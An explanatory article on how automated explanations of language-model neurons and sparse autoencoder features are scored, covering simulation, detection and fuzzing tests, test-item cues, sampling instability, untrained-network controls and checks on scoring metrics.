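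Simulation is the most demanding task, because the judge has to find the right tokens and estimate their activations. Detection can't show whether the explanation identifies the right token. If a feature fires only on the word "Bridge" in texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, the explanation "tourism in San Francisco" might still score well. Fuzzing tests tokens, but the judge doesn't have to find them, and an explanation that leaves out the context can still score well. Neither detection nor fuzzing tests how strongly the feature fires.

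The same explanation can therefore score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues report that "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the marked verbs, but the explanation is too vague about the context for the judge to pick out the passages where the feature fires. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A marked web address is easy to tell from other marked text, but in simulation the judge had to work out which parts of the address make the feature fire.

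Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one task where possible.

### A correlation worked by hand

Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, and the judge predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists have an average of 2. The deviations from it are −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the activations and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding up gives 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so

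$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

The judge missed one of the two firings, which is a recall of 50%, but this cost only 0.03. Other predictions for the same five tokens fare very differently:

| Prediction | What changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | Misses the weak firing | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 | Doubles every prediction | 0.97 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0, 0 | Adds a strong false alarm | 0.53 |
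| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | Misses the strong firing, gets the weak one exactly right | 0 |

Multiplying all predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the correlation the same (Chen, 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*). Doubling the predictions, for example, doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. A high simulation score is therefore evidence that the judge can predict where the feature fires strongly, but not that the predicted activations have the right size. It is also weak evidence about weak firings.

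### From neurons to features

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL, which are the individual units in the model's feed-forward layers. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), they ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model, took the five on which a neuron was most active, and showed these to GPT-4 with the neuron's activation on each token. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then simulated the neuron on other excerpts.

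They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the vast majority scored poorly. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation to account for them improved the scores, as did using a more capable model to write the explanations.

Lee and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-3.5 as the judge. GPT-4's explanations scored an average of 0.12 on random neurons and only 0.23 on neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original work. The weaker judge probably accounts for some of this drop. Some drop is also expected when neurons are chosen for their high scores and measured again, because part of a high score is luck. Yet five of the researchers, who didn't know which prompt had produced each explanation, gave GPT-4's explanations of such neurons an average rating of 4.4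 on a scale of 1 to 5. An explanation can evidently look convincing next to a neuron's activations and still predict them poorly.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) judges the same GPT-4 explanations by a stricter standard. It treats each one as the claim that a neuron activates on *all and only* the texts that refer to a concept, and finds high error rates even for the most confident explanations. The worked example shows how the correlation can be high even when the neuron doesn't activate on some texts that refer to the concept.

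One reason for the low scores is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A short description is unlikely to cover all of these. If sparse autoencoder features come closer to representing one concept each, their explanations should predict firing better.

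To test this, Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 explain each feature of their one-layer model from 49 examples, then predict its activations on 60 new nine-token examples, for 540 predictions per feature. They did the same for the model's neurons and found that feature activations were much easier to predict than neuron activations. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which falls more when weak firings are missed. In the worked example it would be 0.79 instead of 0.97.

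One of the researchers also scored features and neurons by hand, without knowing which was which, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis. The automated results agree with these scores, although the automated comparison isn't perfectly even. On randomly chosen text, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's, so the mix of firing and non-firing tokens differed between the two tests.

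Templeton and colleagues repeated the automated comparison on 100 random features and 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and judge. The features again scored significantly higher on average than the neurons. This result is better evidence about the typical feature than the grades for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which the researchers had picked because it was straightforward to interpret.

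### Scoring millions of features

Simulation is too expensive for the largest dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. The cheapest form of simulation costs $3,600, and a form in which the judge writes out its predictions token by token costs $18,700. Writing the explanations costs less than scoring them, at about $200 for a million features.

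They also argue that asking yes-or-no questions loses little. A feature's activation is zero on nearly all tokens, so a predictor could capture most of the variance by outputting the feature's average non-zero activation wherever it predicts a firing and zero elsewhere.

For their main comparisons, they scored each explanation on 100 passages with a firing and 100 without. The median scores were:

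| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random explanations) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons (32 most active per token) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons (32 most active per token) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

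Features score higher than neurons in both models, even though Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones. But a score of 0.76 is about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction. Scores also vary a lot between features. In the larger Gemma dictionary, a quarter of features scored below 0.67 on fuzzing and a quarter scored above 0.86.

Better explanations would not necessarily close the gap. Human-written explanations for 100 of the features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as Llama's. Their advantage was clearer in simulation, where they scored 0.36 against Llama's 0.29.

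### Judges and human raters

A prediction score depends on the judge as well as the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to different judges, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.70 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Simulation scores did differ between the two stronger judges, at 0.33 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B.

To check the scores against human judgement, people rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and 0.32 for a method that takes less compute and compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passage. Fuzzing scores are therefore a reasonable substitute for human ratings when averaged over many features, but fuzzing will often rank two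 individual explanations differently from how a person would.

Human ratings are also inexact. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, calculated how to spend about $2.20 per explanation on crowdsourced ratings. With three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, the expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20% to 25%, depending on how the ratings were combined.

More recent scores for sparse autoencoder features are in a similar range. Chen recomputed 1,001 fuzzing runs from 2025 for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, stored on the public website Neuronpedia. The average score was 0.838: 0.864 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. Chen also found that a rule that doesn't use the explanation can do better on the same items, so these scores need caution.

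Chen's simulation scores are much lower. On ordinary web text, the average for 49 features was 0.331 with Jev and 0.194 with an open model of 8 billion parameters. Jev is a commercial model that chooses between fixed answer options. Shuffling the explanations between features reduced both averages to below 0.02, so the models were using the explanations. For comparison, the simulations OpenAI published in 2023 had an average correlation of 0.160 on a sample of 400 neurons.

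Researchers still use activation correlation to compare explanation methods. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into components, explains each one, and revises the explanations using the neuron's activations. In three open models, this gave higher correlations than explaining the neuron in a single pass.

A low score can also come from the feature rather than the explanation. A judge who reads "words that start with S" will predict a firing on "short", wrongly if a more specific feature has absorbed that word. The explanation could list such exceptions, but Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, try to remove them by adding a training penalty that discourages features with similar decoder vectors from sharing a concept between them. They report less absorption without a loss of reconstruction quality, which would make the simple explanation more accurate.

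### How the choice of passages changes the score

Bills and colleagues scored explanations on a mix of a neuron's most activating passages and random ones. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a sparse feature, which doesn't fire on most random passages, this effectively tests whether the judge can tell large activations from zero. Weak firings barely affect the score. Many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to only one if we look only at their top activations.

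Paulo and colleagues divided each feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took ten test passages from each, so that the test included weaker firings. Explanations based only on top activations were good at rejecting passages where the feature didn't fire, but missed more of the weak firings. For one feature, the explanation based on top activations described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. The explanation based on the whole range was broader and also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. It scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. A test on top activations alone could have hidden this difference.

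Sampling from the whole activation range can also make explanations worse. For another feature, the passages with the highest activations were clearly about food, often leftovers, and an explanation based on them scored 0.89 on detection. Given passages from the whole range, the explainer produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

The passages without a firing matter just as much. For the feature that fires only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, adds that "*stop* after *don't*" would be too narrow. A test can catch the narrow explanation with passages where the feature fires on "can't stop", but to catch the broad one it needs passages that contain "stop" where the feature doesn't fire. If "stop" makes up 1 token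 in 10,000, then 100 random passages of 32 tokens will contain it about 0.3 times on average, so most tests with random passages would include none of the passages needed to catch the broad explanation.

Researchers have to add near misses like these on purpose. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, a third of the test examples showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses through features with similar decoder vectors, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations failed to distinguish such features. Their main scores use random passages where the feature doesn't fire, so these scores may be too high for explanations that are too broad.

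Bricken and colleagues tried to approximate the natural proportions of text by weighting each example according to how common it is. This brought back the base-rate problem, because most of their features fire on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million tokens, so almost all the weight went to text on which the feature doesn't fire. The weighting heavily penalised even a small false alarm rate, which pushed many scores to nearly zero and favoured overly restrictive explanations.

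Chen compared short snippets centred on a feature's strongest activation with passages cut from natural text at random places. Jev's simulation scores were higher on the snippets for 44 of 49 features, although the two sets also differed in length and composition. The features ranked in a fairly similar order on both sets (Spearman correlation 0.73). Chen also cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, which found that the choice of corpus and examples changed scores more than the autoencoder's architecture did. A small difference in scores between autoencoders from two papers may therefore be due to the test passages.

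The corpus can even change which concept a unit seems to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave the language model BERT a large set of sentences and looked at those that activated a chosen neuron most strongly. The neuron seemed to encode a single, simple concept. When they repeated this with a second and a third dataset, the same neuron seemed to encode a different concept each time. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

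Holding out some of the sentences doesn't solve this problem, because an explanation based on one dataset could predict activations well on unseen sentences from that dataset and fail on the other two. A more varied corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and notes that the top passages for each of its neurons came from at least two of those datasets. It concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

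The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders. In Paulo and colleagues' dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% of features never fired in 10 million tokens of one corpus, but only 1% never fired in a sample from the Pile. The median detection scores were close, at 0.74 and 0.76, which suggests that explanations work about equally well on the two corpora on average, but doesn't show that any particular explanation would work on both.

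### What successful prediction supports

An explainer can nearly always find a description that fits the passages it has seen, so a good fit to those passages is weak evidence. New passages provide a real test because a specific explanation makes predictions about them that can be wrong. "Food, often leftovers" implies that the feature should not fire on a passage about car repairs, and the score falls if it does. A vague explanation rules out very little, but it also gives the judge little help in predicting when the feature fires. The food feature's vague description, for example, scored 0.54. Random explanations score about 0.51, so a score of 0.89 is evidence that the explanation contains correct information about the feature, provided the test items aren't constructed in a way that reveals the answers.

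The score is evidence that this judge, given this explanation, can predict when the feature fires with the measured accuracy on passages selected the same way from the same corpus. It doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. OpenAI warns in its summary that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on text unlike the test passages, because they only describe a correlation.

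A high score also doesn't rule out other explanations that would score as well. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "suspension bridges in California" lead to the same predictions unless the test includes a passage about another suspension bridge in California, such as the Vincent Thomas Bridge in Los Angeles.

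## What can produce a good prediction score without a good explanation

A prediction score can be good even when the explanation contributed little to it. The test items may contain clues to their answers, the score may depend on which passages were sampled, or the features may reflect patterns in text that even an untrained network would preserve. The scoring formula may also fail to penalize some kinds of error.

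### Cues in the test items

An explanation-free rule predicts firing from how a test item was built. It can use the tokens' positions, the marks on them and which passage they belong to, but not the explanation or the text. If such a rule does as well as the judge, the judge's score alone can't show that the explanation is any good.

In an October 2026 preprint, Chen tried rules of this kind on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A test typically has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. The rule "answer yes if the centre token is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the original language-model judges.

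The rule works because of how the pipeline prepares the passages:

1. It cuts each firing passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. This puts the peak on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of cases.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, so the peak always gets a mark.
3. In passages without a firing, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. But it resets the random number generator each time, so the marks land on the same positions in every passage, and these almost never include the centre.

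The number of marks is a second cue, and a rule that only counts marks scores 0.969. Passages where the feature fires have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6, because the pipeline counts active tokens more loosely when it sets the number of marks for passages where the feature doesn't fire.

Chen also derives an upper bound on what rules like these can achieve. Let $q_+$ be the share of firing passages on which a rule answers yes, and $q_-$ the share of non-firing passages on which it does. Then

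$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(q_+ + (1 - q_-)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + q_+ - q_-\big)$$

If the rule reads only the marks, $q_+ - q_-$ can't exceed the total variation distance $\text{TV}$ between the marks on the two kinds of passage. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of mark patterns. Therefore

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

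A score of 0.979 means the centre has a mark about 96 percentage points more often in firing passages than in non-firing ones. If the marks followed the same distribution in both groups, $\text{TV}$ would be zero and every rule that reads only the marks would score exactly 0.5. Chen proposes one way to do this, which is to give each non-firing passage the marks of a randomly chosen firing passage, but did not build or test it.

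The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the tests. If the marks in non-firing passages had truly random positions, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would include the centre about 21% of the time. The centre rule would then score 0.880 and beat the judges on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not clearly more than half. The counting rule doesn't depend on the positions, so its score would still be 0.969.

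A rule can score higher than the judges even if the judges didn't follow it. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the items where the centre cue gave the wrong answer, 16 for each of three judges. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 firing passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-firing passages with a marked one. They don't seem to have relied on the centre, although 16 items are very few. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule also did well (Spearman correlation about 0.3).

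Chen found cues in other test sets too. The scores in the last row of this table are correlations, and the others are balanced accuracies.

| Test items | Explanation-free rule | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fuzzing | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current pipeline, fuzzing | Token 25 of 32 is unmarked | 0.978 | – |
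| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation | Passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma result comes from only 12 features. Chen also found that EleutherAI's pipeline had already shown the explainer 10 of each feature's 50 test passages, so those passages don't test whether the explanation works on new text.

### Telling passages apart

Cropping also makes simulation easier. Suppose a feature fires only on the centre token of its 20 firing passages, always with the same strength. Predicting 1 on the centre token of all 25 passages and 0 everywhere else gives a correlation of 0.89. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens, and their strength varies. On the 500 GPT-2 features, the same prediction gives an average correlation of 0.732. Jev, the commercial model that Chen used as a judge, averaged 0.478 on 49 features from the same autoencoder.

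OpenAI's 2023 simulation tests provide a different cue because they mix a neuron's most activating passages with random ones. For example, if two four-token passages have activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, predicting 2 for every token in the first and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though the prediction doesn't identify which token in the first passage activates the neuron.

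Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat{B}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in the actual activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that assigns every token its passage's true average scores exactly $\sqrt{B}$.

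On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, such a predictor would average 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No real judge knows the true averages, but OpenAI's files list the five most activating passages first, and a predictor that marks only those five as active scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used it. Still, a predictor can reach a correlation of 0.16 on these items without any skill at picking out tokens.

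Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on the same neurons and explanations, but 0.027 of that gain came from telling passages apart and only 0.010 from predicting tokens within them.

### Natural text and shuffled explanations

Chen removed the position cue by cutting 64-token passages from ordinary web text, so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in the passage. Each of the 49 features had five passages around a firing and five random ones. As a second control, Chen shuffled the explanations, so that the judge saw the same passages with another feature's explanation.

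| Predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from its true activations | 0.171 |
| True average of each passage | 0.166 |

Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, comes from within passages. The open Llama model's score is not distinguishable from that of the best position for each feature. That is a hard standard to meet, since choosing the best position requires knowing the answers in advance.

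Jev's developer doesn't disclose its architecture or training data, so outsiders can't check why it does better. Chen presents Jev as proof that a judge can pass these controls and does not recommend it over other judges. All 49 features also come from one autoencoder for a small, old model.

Items can contain cues that predict firing even when shuffled explanations score low. Chen trained a small model on the cropped passages of 360 features to predict firing from the explanation and the text. It scored 0.526 on new features, and only 31% of that with shuffled explanations. But the same architecture, trained without any explanations, reached 83% of the original score. A wrong explanation pulls predictions away from the right tokens, so the shuffled score can be far below what a model could achieve with no explanation. This is a good reason to also report the score of a rule that doesn't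 use explanations.

For choosing between features, the ranking of their scores matters more than the level. Chen ran a test, specified in advance, of whether the centre cue had distorted Jev's ranking. Jev's scores on the cropped passages correlated at 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and at 0.73 with Jev's own scores on natural text. If the cue had been the main influence, the first correlation should have been larger, so the test did not show that the cue reorders features. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because on artificial rankings that mixed the cue with the natural-text scores, it detected the cue only at a weight of 0.6 or more.

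### Corpus, sampling and wording

Even with sound test items, rerunning the same test with different passages may change a feature's score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this by scoring the same features repeatedly while changing one setting at a time. It used autoencoders for two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash was always the judge.

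They report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the setting changes. At 0, two scores of the same feature are no more alike than the scores of two different features, and estimates can come out slightly below that. The values for Pythia-160M were:

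| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (four) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of passages (five) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explainer (two models) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation (original and three paraphrases) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Similar explanations can get very different simulation scores. For each of five draws, the researchers picked 10 passages at random from a feature's 100 most activating ones. One feature got nearly the same explanation in every draw, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 each time.

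The rankings were unstable too. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten from another draw about as much as two random selections would. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to choose individual features for further study.

Some of this instability may be specific to the experiment. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M also varied between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. If each feature's passages vary independently, averages over more than 200 features should differ by only a few hundredths, so something that affected all features in a draw at once must have contributed. Another pipeline might not have this problem. But a shift common to all features wouldn't change their ranking, so it can't explain the lack of overlap between the top tens.

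The fuzzing results need similar caution because average scores in the corpus and draw experiments on Pythia-160M were between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. When nearly all features score close to chance, they have few stable differences, so the intraclass correlation will be low. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores of around 0.76 leave more room for real differences between features.

A feature for programming terms may rightly score lower on Wikipedia than on code. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped less than chance would predict even between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text.

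They conclude that these settings matter more than the autoencoder's architecture. They attribute 50% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M to the draw, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the architecture. The largest difference between two architectures on that model was 0.44 standard deviations in simulation, and the same pair differed by 0.01 in fuzzing. These shares depend on the options compared. Source code and Wikipedia are very different corpora, while the three architectures were all reasonable designs. Including a bad autoencoder would have given architecture a larger share.

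Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found much less noise in the automated interpretability score from SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. This score is based on detection. Five runs on one Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, each with a different random seed, gave an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The scores from two single runs would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

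The two results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a single feature's score from the average over many, because the average can be stable even when individual scores vary a lot from run to run. If each feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, and the scores vary independently, the average over 600 features has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√600, or about 0.004.

A stable average may still fail to separate good autoencoders from slightly better ones. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise from training. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and none is the automated interpretability score. Chanin also points out that an arbitrary function of the features would give repeatable results without measuring anything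 useful. He could check some of the other metrics against known correct answers in artificial data, but not the interpretability score, because it needs real text.

### Untrained networks

Researchers usually want explanations to describe something the language model has learned. To check whether a high score is evidence of this, we can run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

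They kept the text, the autoencoder's design and training, the explainer and the judge the same, and changed only the network that supplied the activations. For each autoencoder, they scored explanations of 100 random features. The results for fuzzing on the largest model were:

| Network | What is random | Does a token always start from the same vector? | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes | Well above chance |
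| Before training | All weights | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with each matrix's trained mean and variance | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All other weights | Yes | Similar to trained |
| Noise control | A new vector for every occurrence of a token | No | Near chance |

The curves for the trained and random networks overlap across the layers. Detection gave similar results, as did autoencoders trained on ten times as much text, which the researchers tried in two of the smaller models. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as model size increased.

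The noise control shows that the high scores come from the word vectors fed into the network. Even in a random network, the word "trainers" starts from the same vector every time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an autoencoder to find it. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network fires on "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, task trainers for patient simulation, and Asics shoes. Another, from a re-randomised network, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A judge can predict firings like these from a very simple explanation.

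A short calculation shows why random weights don't destroy this structure. Suppose the input is a combination of a few active causes, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros, the columns of $D$ are directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. If the new directions remain distinct enough, an autoencoder can find them as it found the old ones. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They leave open whether preserving the inputs' sparse structure or adding to it matters more in the full networks.

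One reply is that text has real patterns in which words occur, and a random network passes them on. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. "Fires on *trainers*" is a true statement about when that feature is active. The score is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence that training put the feature there, or that the feature represents a meaning such as coaching.

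The experiment also doesn't show that trained and random networks have the same kinds of features. To compare them, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations spread across the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, where features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and could still be explained well, a difference the average score does not show.

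Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, as the researchers acknowledge. Bricken and colleagues' features for "the" in different contexts would have an entropy near zero, even though predicting when they fire requires understanding the context. The same would be true of a feature that fired on "trainers" only when the word means shoes.

The comparison between trained and random networks also depends on the subject matter. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A rare word in language often corresponds directly to a rare concept, but a chess concept such as a knight fork depends on how several pieces are arranged. A random network is therefore less likely to preserve the chess concept in a form that an autoencoder can detect.

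### Weak dictionaries

A random-network control trains the autoencoder on a language model with random weights. Another control keeps the trained language model but uses a worse dictionary. If the prediction score stays high with the worse dictionary, it is weak evidence of the dictionary's quality.

Heap and colleagues provide some evidence of this in Pythia-1B. Their standard autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, with 32 active per token. A smaller one had only twice as many features as dimensions, with four active per token. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but its explanations scored similarly. Explanations for an autoencoder trained on just one million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones. Explanation scores can therefore reveal that an autoencoder is badly undertrained,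 at least in later layers, but may not reveal that it is far too small.

Van der Ben and colleagues cite *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that autoencoders may detect only a small subset of the true features even when their reconstruction and sparsity are good.

### Checks on the metric

A bad explanation can also score well because of the formula that turns predictions into a score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng check for this by removing some of the labels that record where a concept is present, or by adding extra ones. A useful metric should give a different score in both cases.

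For example, suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in a million and an explanation picks out exactly those, so that every metric starts at 1. We can make the explanation too narrow by removing half of its tokens, or too broad by adding 100 tokens on which the feature doesn't fire:

| Metric | Too narrow (50 tokens) | Too broad (200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
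| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes with either error. Precision doesn't reflect the narrow explanation's error, and recall and balanced accuracy don't reflect the broad one's. Of these six metrics, only F1 and the correlation clearly reflect both errors.

These numbers assume that we test on all million tokens. A small random set of non-firing passages would usually contain none of the wrongly included tokens, as with the explanation "stop", and the broad explanation would then look perfect on all six metrics. Running the check on the actual test items is therefore safer than relying on the formula's general behaviour.

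Paraphrasing an explanation is the reverse check, because it should not change the score. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, simulation and detection mostly passed this check, but fuzzing did not.

### What to report beside a score

At a minimum, a prediction score should come with four other numbers:

| Number | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items | The way the items were built gives away the answers |
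| Score of the same judge with shuffled explanations | The judge would predict as well with any explanation |
| Score of the same procedure on a random network | The features reflect only what an untrained network passes on |
| The feature's natural firing rate | The test set makes firing look easier to predict than it is |

Chen regards a score as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled. This standard is strict, since a judge that fails it may still have read the explanation carefully. The random network is a control for claims about what a model has learned, so a researcher who only wants to know when a feature fires can accept a high score on it.

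Van der Ben and colleagues also recommend reporting the corpus, how the passages were chosen, the number of independent draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of score stability. The easiest way to measure stability is to repeat the draw.

Estimating from a score how well predictions would do on ordinary text requires the feature's firing rate. If a feature rarely fires, most of its predicted firings there can be false alarms even when the score is high.

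## Predicting which concepts get a feature from how often they occur

Researchers can only score predictions of when a feature fires if the dictionary has that feature, and it may not have one for the concept they care about. The best-known attempt to predict whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept uses only how often the concept's name occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues published it in May 2024 with their work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

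### From a concept to its feature

They wanted to know how completely their features covered families of concepts, such as the world's major cities. Nobody can read through 34 million explanations looking for Nairobi, so Templeton and colleagues started from the concept:

1. Give the model a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and see which features fire on the last token.
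2. Take the five features with the highest activations and have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of each.
3. Have a person read the five explanations and judge whether one of them specifically names the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the feature fires on.

The third step needs a strict rule because almost any feature that fires on Feynman's name will have something to do with him. An explanation that mentions mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely counts, but one that says "such as" Feynman doesn't, so the verdict in a borderline case like this depends on which word the explainer happened to choose.

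The procedure misses a dedicated feature that ranks sixth on the last token or whose explanation is too general. It can also wrongly count a concept as having its own feature, because it accepts a feature for only part of the concept. For example, a feature that fired only on tomato sauce could count for "tomato". A single prompt also can't show whether the feature fires reliably when the concept comes up elsewhere.

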